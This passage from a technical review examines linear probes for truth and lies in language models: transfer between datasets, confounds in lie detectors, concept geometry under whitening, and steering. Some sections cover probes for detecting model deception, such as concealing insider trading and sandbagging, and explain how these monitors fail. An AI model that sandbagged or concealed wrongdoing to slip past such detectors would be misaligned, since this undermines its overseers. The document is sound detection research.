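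Larger and newer models seem to have more consistent truth directions. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Success required an AUC above 0.5, which is a low bar. This criterion also counts an AUC near 0 as a failure, just like an AUC of 0.5, even though an AUC near 0 shows that the probe has found a strong signal with the wrong sign.

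The choice of layer could explain some of these failures. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, where g and p are about equally strong. The model might have passed on more topics a few layers later. They also tested a copy of the model with random weights. On a dataset about classes of animals, probes on this copy had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

### How orthogonal the directions are

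Also in June 2025, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues came to a much more negative conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had language models answer questions from seven datasets, on subjects including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic, and trained a probe on each dataset to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Most probes did much worse on the other datasets than on their own. Azizian and colleagues conclude that a model has several irreconcilable geometries of truth.

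They describe most pairs of directions as nearly orthogonal, by which they mean a cosine below 0.5, or an angle above 60 degrees. But in the 3,584 dimensions of their main model, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.013, and 0.5 is about thirty standard deviations from zero. Two vectors have a cosine of 0.5 when half of each vector's squared length comes from a shared component and the rest is unrelated. Some of their pairs were closer than this, such as the directions for two sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which had a cosine above 0.7. Sampling noise and the difference between weights and patterns can also make such cosines too low.

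They also found that adding the seven separately trained weight vectors gave about the same accuracy as training one probe on all seven datasets. They take this as evidence that the directions don't overlap, arguing that overlap would cause destructive interference in the sum. But vectors that share a component reinforce it when added, and only opposed components cancel. A better argument is that no weighted sum of six probes matched the seventh on its own dataset. This shows that each direction has a part the others lack, but the directions could still overlap.

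Probes with almost orthogonal weights can also transfer very well. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, studied Llama-3.3-70B, and the ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of their datasets. Yet a probe trained on definitions ("A triangle has three sides") had an AUC of 0.99 on empirical facts. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mostly along fewer than 200 directions. Components of the weights outside those directions hardly affect any score, but they count fully in the cosine. Ying and colleagues therefore weight it by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

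cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

The cosine after whitening, cos_Σ, is the correlation between the two probes' scores. It predicted the AUC of transferred probes with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues leave the theory behind this to future work, but the algebra explains most of it. Let v be the LDA probe for the test dataset, so that v = Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference in means. The numerator of cos_Σ, uᵀΣv, is then uᵀδ, the difference between the average scores that probe u gives to true and false examples. So cos_Σ largely measures how well u separates the test data. It describes similarity better than the ordinary cosine does, but finding v requires labels from the test dataset, and with those labels one could measure the transfer directly.

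### True statements labelled as lies

Ying and colleagues also tested how widely truth probes transfer. Probes for definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics mostly worked on one another's datasets. They failed on two datasets about lying, with AUCs of around 0.55.

The first consists of sycophantic answers. The model answered a science question, then saw it again with a note from an expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, the new answer counted as a lie. But a person who hears that a physics professor disagrees may honestly reconsider, and so might a model. In that case, incorrect labels would partly explain the probe's failure.

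Truth probes did better on sycophancy in base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants, than in chat models. The AUC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in their chat versions. Ying and colleagues infer that chat training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood. In two Qwen models, however, the directions for truth and sycophancy moved apart only when the probes had a stronger penalty.

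In the second dataset, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues label the true ones as lies. A probe trained on these labels had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary truth datasets. A score below chance is expected because the labels reverse literal truth.

They then trained one probe on all the datasets, and it did well on each, about as well as the best single-dataset probes. They take this as evidence for a general truth direction that the separate probes had missed. But a direction for literal truth alone could not do well on both ordinary statements and statements with reversed labels. The joint probe must have found something else, perhaps whether a statement is what the context calls for, or a combination of several signals.

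### A shared part and a specific part

Low cosines, poor transfer and a successful joint probe can all be consequences of the same geometry. Suppose that the probe for dataset i finds

wᵢ = t + 2cᵢ

where t is a truth direction shared by all datasets and cᵢ is specific to one of them. Each has length 1, and all are at right angles to one another. Every probe then has length √5, and the only overlap between two probes comes from t, so

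cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) = 1 / (√5 × √5) = 0.2

The probes are 78 degrees apart, although all of them contain the same truth direction. Now average n of them. The shared part stays at length 1, while the specific parts point in different directions and partly cancel, leaving a combined length of 2/√n. The cosine between the average and t is

1 / √(1 + 4/n)

This is 0.45 for one probe, 0.71 for four, 0.82 for eight and 0.95 for forty. (In 2024, Liu and colleagues found that training on more than 40 datasets gave a probe that transferred well.)

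The geometry also determines the AUCs. Suppose that true and false examples in dataset i differ along wᵢ, that the noise is equal in all directions, and that each probe has an AUC of 0.98 on its own dataset. The second row of the table gives the results if the datasets share nothing at all:

| | One probe, own dataset | One probe, another dataset | Average of eight, on one of the eight | Average of eight, new dataset |
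|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared part plus specific part | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Specific parts only | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

From the first row, a researcher could correctly report either that the joint probe is far worse on a new dataset than that dataset's own probe (0.77 against 0.98) or that joint training improves transfer (0.77 against 0.66).

The second row shows why success on the training datasets is not enough evidence of a single direction. A probe that combines eight unrelated signals still reaches an AUC of 0.77 on each of the eight datasets, and with less noise it could be almost perfect. Only testing it on a new dataset would show that the signals have nothing in common. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on both of the difficult datasets, so its success doesn't settle whether truth has one direction or many. They suggest that general directions may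 be combinations of more specific ones.

### Datasets left out of training

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, did hold out datasets. They first trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested it on three other datasets. They then trained joint probes on three of the four datasets and tested them on the remaining one. The table gives the average AUC on the three datasets other than TruthfulQA:

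| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

In the five larger models, the joint probes must have used some signal that isn't specific to their training datasets. The GPT-2 models hardly improved, which could be because they are smaller or because they are the only ones without instruction training. The larger models may have improved because one training dataset resembles the target, rather than because dataset-specific signals cancelled out. Testing each of the three training datasets separately would show which explanation is right.

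The averages leave out a fifth dataset, HaluEval. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had an AUC of only 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, while a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with an absolute cosine of 0.08. Cho and colleagues attribute the failure to the different structure of HaluEval's examples, which include a passage of text. But perpendicular directions alone would tend to give an AUC near 0.5. For the AUC to fall to 0.18, some property must accompany correct answers in one dataset and wrong answers in the other, as polarity does for plain and negated statements.

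Azizian and colleagues had also trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh, and found that these probes did much worse than one trained on the seventh dataset itself. They used the models' own answers rather than ready-made ones, as Cho and colleagues did. Detecting that a model is about to make a mistake may be harder than recognising a false statement, and the clues may differ more from task to task.

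### Better labels and fewer directions

Researchers can also try to remove the specific part without adding datasets. A model's correct answers may be shorter than its wrong ones, and a probe can learn length instead of correctness. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was right. Correct and wrong answers are each followed by "True" and "False" equally often, so an answer's length or style alone no longer predicts whether the word is right.

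They trained small nonlinear probes on TriviaQA and tested them on two other sets of questions. The ordinary probes in the table predict directly whether the answer is correct:

| Model | HaluEval, ordinary | HaluEval, balanced | PopQA, ordinary | PopQA, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

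The balanced labels helped in five of six cases, but the scores remain modest. The two kinds of probe also used different token positions, which may explain some of the improvement. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that a nonlinear probe can bring the confound back by combining the added word with the answer's length, and learning that "True" is right after short answers and "False" after long ones. A linear probe can't form this combination by itself, so the linear results are more informative about the model. LDA, the best linear method on TriviaQA, had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.70 on HaluEval and 0.56 to 0.66 on PopQA. These are above chance, which suggests that the models represent whether the added word fits the answer.

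Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and restricted the directions it could use. Without the restriction, the probe had an AUC of 0.71 on a dataset in which the model may conceal insider trading in a report, and 0.61 on one about sandbagging, meaning deliberately poor performance. They then chose 8 to 15 of the top 100 principal components, adding whichever most improved the score on the new dataset. The probe's weights were still trained only on role-play, but its AUCs rose to 0.93 and 0.83.

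The selection used labels from the new dataset, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that the role-play data contained a transferable signal the ordinary probe had missed. Even if the directions for role-play and insider trading were unrelated, about half of their 100 components would have the same sign by chance. Keeping only those would give a vector with a cosine of about 0.45 with the insider-trading direction. Yoo and Skapars scored on separate examples, but this does not prevent the problem, because those examples share the same insider-trading direction. A useful control would apply the same selection to a probe for an unrelated concept.

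Their other method avoids the problem. A language model that had not seen the new datasets read examples that scored high or low on each component and judged how well the contrast between them would generalise. Using the 19 components it rated highest raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.88 for insider trading, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 for sandbagging.

### Erasing what the datasets share

Another test removes the suspected shared direction from the activations and trains new probes on what remains. In the example, after removing t, each new probe would still be accurate on its own dataset, but its accuracy on the other datasets would fall to chance. If the new probes still transferred, the datasets would have to share something besides t. If the joint probe had only combined unrelated signals, probes would not have transferred between datasets even before the removal.

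Ying and colleagues removed the joint probe's weight vector, trained a new joint probe, and repeated this several times. The first five directions were at right angles to one another, and each predicted truth in every dataset. After removing these and others shared by smaller groups of datasets, they still found directions that predicted truth in one dataset but were near chance in the rest. They conclude that a model has truth directions at every level of generality.

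However, five working directions don't imply five separate representations of truth. Removing a probe's weight vector removes the concept completely only if the weights point along the difference in means. In the restaurant reviews from the first section, the LDA direction for sentiment is (5, −3). Removing it leaves the direction (3, 5), which still orders 11 of the 16 pairs of positive and negative reviews correctly, although the reviews have only one kind of sentiment.

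A second method, LEACE, doesn't have this weakness, because it changes the activations so that no linear probe can predict the erased labels. Ying and colleagues used it to erase truth for one dataset at a time, then trained probes on the others. Those probes remained accurate on their own datasets, but which other datasets they transferred to depended on the dataset that had been erased. This is difficult to explain with a single t, and suggests that different groups of datasets share different directions. When they fitted a model of the overlaps to these results, most weight went to directions shared by three to six datasets.

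### What role-play revealed

Averaging over datasets cancels only the parts that differ between them. If true answers are also the obedient answers in every dataset, the joint direction will include obedience, and testing on a held-out dataset of the same kind won't reveal it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) looks for such shared confounds by comparing eight existing linear probes for truth, lies and deception, which differ mainly in their training data.

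In one experiment, three language models answered factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from Harry Potter. There were 15 characters and 8,916 answers. A false answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an assistant, even if the character would believe it.

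In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, the true and false answers both followed the character's prompt. Three further tests made the true answer less likely than the false one, contrary to a character's private belief, or disobedient. In the obedience test, for example, the model has to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]". These are the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rate the false answer as more truthful:

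| Training data | Original prompts | Character's prompt for both | True answer unlikely | True answer against belief | True answer disobedient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
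| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

The first two rows are versions of the same probe. Most of the probes score well with the original prompts. When both answers follow the character's prompt, several scores fall sharply, and three are below chance. On the obedience test, every probe but one scored the disobedient truth below the obedient falsehood. The exception scored 0.96, but its signs were reversed on other tests, so this score isn't evidence that it is a good probe.

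The probe trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt stayed at about 0.90 on the characters, presumably because matching the prompts kept it from learning to detect an instruction to lie. Matching did not help with the obedience confound, where the probe scored 0.03.

The "Did you lie?" probe changed most. Von Klinski and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.33 when the answers followed the character's prompt, and 0.99 when the same answers followed the helpful assistant's prompt. A flat-earther would consider "The Earth is round" a lie, so the probe may be following the character's beliefs. Such a probe would fail to protect users from false claims, but it would be correct for checking whether the character is sincere.

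von Klinski and colleagues then built a new probe by adding one kind of example to the simple true and false statements. In the added examples, an instruction demands the wrong answer to a question, such as "No" to whether oxygen has the symbol O, and the label still follows the facts. The new probe reached 0.98 on both character tests and 1.00 on the other three. It was designed to pass those three, but its training data contained no characters, so the 0.98 is better evidence. A version without the chemical symbols did equally well, which suggests that the conflict with instructions made the difference rather than the extra topic.

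On two Gemma models, the new probe scored between 0.90 and 0.99 on the character tests. It was weakest on fictional characters, with an AUC of 0.69 for the Harry Potter wizard in Gemma 3 when both answers followed the wizard's prompt. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three confound tests almost perfectly but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt, so likelihood, private belief and obedience to a formatting rule don't explain that failure. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that there are other confounds still to be found.

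## Would orthogonal concepts and simplices appear by chance?

Some researchers report that concept vectors are orthogonal. This needs a different check from the high cosines that researchers look for when comparing truth probes, because unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. The main example is the claim that language models represent hierarchies (such as animals and mammals) through orthogonal vectors, and sets of alternatives (such as mammals, birds and fish) as the corners of a simplex.

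### Why researchers have to choose an inner product

The claim concerns the vectors at a model's output. A language model has a vector γ(y) for every word y in its vocabulary, and it computes a vector λ(x) for the text so far, x. The probability that y comes next is proportional to

exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

Stretching the space of word vectors can leave all these probabilities unchanged, so training doesn't determine the angles between them. To measure these angles, a researcher has to choose an inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles.

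Park and colleagues based their inner product on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and language (English or French) are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They define a causal inner product as one that makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal.

Finding one directly would take reliable vectors for a huge number of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assumed that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing one concept reveals nothing about a separable one. This leaves a family of inner products with one free number per dimension. They set all these numbers to 1, and they acknowledge that they have no principle for doing so. (The choice amounts to assuming that a set of separable concepts, one per dimension, all vary equally across the vocabulary.) The result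 is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v

where C is the covariance matrix of the output-word vectors. This is the ordinary dot product after whitening those vectors.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that in models such as Llama-2, many unrelated concepts are nearly orthogonal even under the ordinary dot product, without whitening.

### Animals and mammals

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to categories. Adding the "animal" vector to a text's vector should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. That is possible only if the vector has the same dot product with every animal word. From this requirement they proved that

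animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

so the mammal vector is the animal vector plus a part at right angles to it. They also proved that k mutually exclusive categories form a simplex with k corners if the model can give them any combination of probabilities.

The proofs assume that perfect category vectors exist, so Park and colleagues looked for them in Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. They took categories from WordNet, a database that records which concepts are kinds of others. They estimated a vector for each category from the whitened vectors of its words, using a form of LDA whose result is close to their average. Across roughly 600 noun categories, the cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector was near zero. It was not near zero when they centred the word vectors without whitening them.

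### Chance cosines

To see what cosine to expect by chance, let one vector lie along an axis and the other point in a random direction. The cosine is then the second vector's coordinate on that axis. The d squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

1/√d

which is 0.022 for d = 2,048. About 95% of random pairs are within 2.5 degrees of a right angle.

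The same reasoning applies to subspaces. In d dimensions, an average of r/d of a random direction's squared length lies in a given r-dimensional subspace. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) uses this fraction as its chance level. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) calculated an average angle of 88.7 degrees between pairs of random low-dimensional subspaces in about 4,000 dimensions.

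These figures assume that all directions are equally likely. If the vectors come from a cloud with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along its principal components, the standard deviation of the cosine is about

√(λ₁² + λ₂² + …) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

If a cloud varies equally along 200 directions and not at all along the rest, the typical cosine between its random vectors is about 0.07 in size, however many coordinates they have. A cosine of 0.1 in unwhitened activations can therefore be less surprising than 1/√d suggests.

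Whitening equalises the variances, which brings the chance level back to 1/√d. It also fixes the average squared dot product over all pairs of words at the value expected for random vectors, so a typical pair has to look unrelated whatever the model has learned. Words in one category can still be much closer together than a typical pair, because pairs within a category make up a tiny share of all pairs.

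### Nonsense categories

Golechha and colleagues argued that the orthogonality and the simplices are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces", first in a blog post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, and then in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025). They ran Park and colleagues' code on emotion words and on five nonsense categories, each a list of around 100 unrelated things. The plots showed the same right angles and simplices as those for animals. They also got these patterns for animal categories after replacing Gemma's output vectors with random ones.

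They explain the result with a vocabulary of six letters, a to f, in a space of six dimensions. Whitening makes the six vectors orthogonal and equally long, say of length 1. (It also subtracts their mean, which changes the angles slightly but not the conclusion.) Now invent a category, "blegg", that contains a, b and c, and a subcategory, "lant", that contains only a. With averages as the category vectors,

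blegg = (a + b + c)/3
lant = a

Both blegg · blegg and blegg · lant are 1/3, so

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 0

exactly as the theorem requires, although the categories mean nothing. (Golechha and colleagues write the blegg vector as a sum, which would give 1 − 3 = −2. The example works with the average, which is also what Park and colleagues' estimate comes to here.) In Gemma, which has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, whitening can't make all the words orthogonal, but for arbitrary categories the result should still hold approximately.

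It doesn't even require the words to be orthogonal. Suppose that a category consists of two equally large subcategories with average vectors x and y. The parent's average is (x + y)/2, and

parent · (x − parent) = (‖x‖² − ‖y‖²)/4

This is zero whenever x and y are equally long, whatever the angle between them, so two near-synonyms or two opposites would pass the test. More generally, a parent's average is the weighted average of its subcategories' averages, so the weighted total of the dot products here is always zero. If some subcategories have a positive dot product, others must have a negative one.

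High dimension therefore only partly explains the right angle, which comes mostly from computing the parent's vector from a set of words that includes the child's words.

### Joy and sadness

One part of the critique was wrong. Golechha and colleagues presented a plot as evidence that sadness is orthogonal to the difference between sadness and joy, and objected that opposites should have opposite vectors. Park replied in the comments that the plot used a vector for sadness and a vector for all emotions, but no vector for joy. Using the critics' word lists, Park measured a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, and 0.68 between sadness and the difference (sadness minus joy).

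Neither cosine is close to zero, given that chance cosines have a standard deviation of 0.022. The positive sign is not very surprising, because both vectors start from the average of the whole vocabulary and both lists contain emotion words. Park also argued that joy and sadness are causally separable, since some texts make both kinds of word likely, so the theory doesn't predict opposite vectors. Golechha and colleagues were still worried about what this means for steering a model from one emotion towards the other.

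### Almost any few points form a simplex

Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. In general, k points form a simplex unless one of them lies in the flat space through the others. In 2,048 dimensions, up to 2,049 random points form a simplex with probability 1, so we learn almost nothing about the model just from knowing that four categories form one.

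A regular simplex isn't much better evidence than orthogonality, because random points also form a nearly regular one. The distance between two unit vectors is √(2 − 2cos θ), where θ is the angle between them, and for random vectors it varies by only about 1% around √2. Real categories should be less regular, with mammals closer to birds than to sandwiches.

The plots also show how tightly a category's words gather at its corner, but for these plots Park and colleagues estimated the vectors from the same words that they then projected. With n unrelated word vectors of equal length in d dimensions, each one's projection onto their average is as long as the average. The words in a nonsense category therefore gather perfectly at their own corner. A new word from the same category lands near zero instead, with a standard deviation of about √(n/d) times the corner's distance from the origin, or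 0.22 times that distance for 100 words.

Park and colleagues also estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out words were close to 1 and random words were close to 0. After they shuffled which word had which vector, the held-out words were close to 0. This is good evidence that the words in most of the categories share a component in Gemma's output vectors, and nonsense categories would fail the test.

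The size of the simplex is also somewhat informative. A reader of the blog post repeated the plots with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary and again got simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those for animals. This is expected, because averaging mostly cancels unrelated vectors but not related ones.

### The baselines in the published version

Park agreed that the original experiments had lacked sufficient baselines, and the version published at ICLR in 2025 adds several. These are the cosines between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector, first with all the words and then with a separate random 70% of the words for each category:

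| Categories | All words | Separate 70% samples |
|---|---|---|
| Real child and real parent | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Shuffled word vectors | Near 0 | About −0.2 |
| Real child and random parent | Far from 0 | Far from 0 |

Random parents are a poor control because they remove both the hierarchy and the words that parent and child share, so they can't show which of the two produced the right angle. They show only that high dimension alone doesn't make the cosine between the parent and child minus parent small. If a random parent is orthogonal to the child and equally long, that cosine is −1/√2, or about −0.71, because the parent appears in both vectors with opposite signs.

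Shuffling is a better control because it keeps the whitened vectors, the category sizes and the nesting, and breaks only the link to meaning. With all the words included, the cosines were still near zero after shuffling. So, as Golechha and colleagues had said, the right angle in that column is not evidence of semantic structure.

Park and colleagues therefore rely on the second column, where the separate samples no longer nest and only the real categories stay near zero. They call the shuffled value of −0.2 highly nontrivial in a high-dimensional space. However, it follows from the sampling. If the word vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the parent has p words and the child has c of them, the expected cosine is about

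−0.3 / √(p/c − 0.4)

This is −0.24 for a parent twice as large as the child and −0.19 for one three times as large. The parent's sampling error enters both vectors with opposite signs, and with separate samples the child's words no longer cancel it. Real categories avoid the problem because their words share a component that is large compared with the sampling error. The second column mostly confirms that this component exists, which the held-out words had already shown more directly.

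A fairer test of the hierarchy would keep the real subcategories and invent only the parents, for example by combining mammals with furniture. The words within each subcategory would still share a component, and the sizes and sampling could stay the same. The formula for two subcategories predicts that these invented parents would also give cosines near zero if the subcategories' vectors are about equally long. If they did, the right angle would not be evidence that Gemma represents mammals as animals.

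The cosines between siblings are more informative. Mammal and bird should share the animal component, so the theory predicts a substantial cosine between them, whereas by chance it would be close to zero. In Gemma, the cosines followed distances in WordNet, and siblings became nearly orthogonal after shuffling. Parents and children stayed similar after shuffling because they still shared words.

The critique is therefore right about the most striking pictures but too sweeping about the rest. Animal and mammal vectors may well have the geometry that the theorem describes, but the pictures should hardly change anyone's confidence in the theory, because the same patterns would almost certainly appear even if it were false. The results for held-out words and sibling cosines are better evidence because they could have come out differently.

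### The same hierarchy from word counts

A geometry that random vectors don't reproduce can still have a simple origin. Words closer together in WordNet tend to occur together more often. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) uses this fact to prove that embeddings built from co-occurrence counts separate broad branches of a hierarchy first and finer ones later.

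Four words are enough to see why. Let the co-occurrence score be 1 for a word with itself, 0.4 for bird with fish and for flower with tree, and 0.1 for any animal with any plant. The matrix of scores has these eigenvectors:

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All four words equal | 1.6 |
| Animals against plants | 1.2 |
| Bird against fish | 0.6 |
| Flower against tree | 0.6 |

The broad contrast has the larger eigenvalue because a word's sibling supports it and only the weaker scores across branches count against it.

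Nava and Wyart tested this order on many 15-word hierarchies from WordNet. They measured the overlap between the space spanned by the top k eigenvectors of the real similarity matrix and the space spanned by the predicted ones. Random spaces would overlap by k/15. For both word2vec embeddings and Gemma's output vectors, the overlap was substantially higher than for shuffled words, and the conclusions for Gemma were similar with and without whitening. This is a stronger test than orthogonality because random vectors would not tend to put broad contrasts first.

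They also repeated the parent-child test on Gemma and on embeddings built only from the fitted relation between distance and co-occurrence, and found cosines near zero in both. Nava and Wyart conclude that the hierarchical geometry is real but doesn't require a mechanism specific to hierarchies. The order of the eigenvectors supports this conclusion better than the cosines do, because nested categories pass the parent-child test so easily.

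### Keeping the spectrum and randomising the directions

Whitening evens out a spectrum in which a few directions have most of the variance, and it does so along the particular directions that the model's vocabulary defines. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) separated these two effects in a test of the causal inner product across 17 models and four pairs of languages.

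Their task was to carry a concept direction from one language to another. They whitened the source direction with the covariance of the source language's output words, rotated it to align the two languages, and reversed the whitening with the target language's covariance. They scored the result by its cosine with the direction computed in the target language, and compared this method with a rotation without whitening.

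They then repeated the procedure with fake covariance matrices. Any covariance matrix can be written as

C = UΛUᵀ

where the columns of U are its principal directions and Λ contains the variances along them. The fake version keeps Λ and replaces U with a random rotation. If the directions in U matter for meaning, real whitening should do better than fake whitening.

Real whitening did no better than fake whitening. It beat the plain rotation in 50.3% of cases, compared with 51.0% for fake whitening, and the average gains in cosine were 0.0009 and 0.0010, respectively. The difference between real and fake was far from significant (p = 0.95). Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit of whitening comes from evening out the spectrum.

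Neither real nor fake whitening helped much, however, so the comparison can't show which ingredient of whitening is useful. They also added 0.1 to every variance before whitening, and where the variances are much smaller than that, both versions do almost nothing. Most importantly, they tested transfer between languages, so the result counts against one expected use of the causal inner product but leaves open whether it makes separable concepts orthogonal.

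Another of their comparisons suggests that the principal directions carry meaning. In four models, they took differences between the output vectors of word pairs that express a concept, such as male and female, and compared them with 1,000 differences between random tokens. The concept differences lay more in the high-variance directions, and the random ones more in the low-variance directions. Rotating the directions at random would erase this contrast. Whitening shrinks the high-variance directions most, so it may remove some conceptual structure along with unwanted variation.

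### Choosing a null

A null model is a version of the data without the structure that a researcher claims to have found. It should keep every other property that could produce the same pattern, usually the dimension, the spectrum and the category sizes.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Dimension | Spectrum, categories, meaning |
| Random output vectors | Dimension, category sizes, nesting | Everything learned in training |
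| Random parent | Real vectors, coherent categories | Nesting and hierarchy |
| Shuffled words | Real vectors, category sizes, nesting | Meaning |
| Invented parent of real subcategories | Real vectors, coherent subcategories, nesting | Hierarchy |
| Random principal directions | Spectrum | Which directions have high variance |
| Gaussian cloud with the same covariance | Spectrum and principal directions | Any further clustering |

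A null model can also preserve some of the structure it is meant to test for. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) revisits a comparison in which clusters of words in language models had seemed hundreds of times better separated than random groupings. The real separation was 1.1 to 1.75 times that of Gaussian clouds with the same covariance and no linguistic structure. But distinct categories add variance along the directions that separate them, and the Gaussian clouds include that variance. The paper therefore treats the remaining excess as a lower bound on what the model has learned.

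Different measurements of the same activations may need different nulls. For classifier accuracy, *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) shuffles the labels, much as a control task does. For geometry shared between eight experimental conditions, it shuffles the coordinates separately in each condition. This keeps the amount of variation within each condition but breaks the alignment between conditions. It also breaks any alignment due to a few coordinates that are large in every condition, so exceeding this null doesn't show that the shared geometry concerns the concept.

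Running the whole analysis on artificial vectors with known angles tests the measurement. *Everyone Was Right* does this for its measure of overlap between the parts of a representation that encode individual words and word classes. The measured overlap stayed near r/d when the artificial parts were orthogonal, and the measure detected when they were not.

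## Does the model use the directions that probes find?

A geometry can differ clearly from chance and still have no effect on what the network does. Dai and colleagues, for example, recovered a belief from early activations, but replacing those activations did not change the output. Many researchers therefore intervene on the activations, and argue that a direction must be real if adding it makes the model more truthful and removing it makes the model less so. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, but it is not conclusive, because the results depend on how strongly and where the researcher intervenes, and because very different vectors can have the same effect.

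### What steering and erasure test

Steering adds a multiple of a direction u to the activation h while the model runs:

h′ = h + αu

Erasure removes the activation's component along u, where u has length 1:

h′ = h − (u·h)u

Steering tests whether adding a vector along u is enough to change the output, and erasure tests whether the output depends on the component already present along u. Neither result implies the other. If a network holds two copies of a concept, steering along either copy may change the output even though erasing one copy does not. Erasing a probe's weight vector can also leave the concept in place, as it did in the restaurant reviews.

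A small push changes an output score, such as the log probability of a word, by about α(r·u), where r is the gradient of that score. Steering therefore measures how the later layers respond to u. Take the earlier network with activations (y₁ + 3z, y₂ + 3z, z), and suppose that its later layers read the two concepts with the perfect weights, (1, 0, −3) and (0, 1, −3). There are two obvious vectors to add if we want more of the first concept:

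| Added vector | Change in first concept's score | Change in second concept's score |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern, (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Probe weights, (1, 0, −3) | 10 | 9 |

The weights have the larger effect, even after adjusting for their greater length, but they change the unrelated second concept almost as much. Which vector steers better depends on whether we compare pushes of equal length or pushes with equal side effects.

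Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at equal side effects, measured by how much each direction disturbed next-word predictions on neutral sentences. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best steering direction was always closer to the difference in means than the best probe was. The best truthfulness probe shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means.

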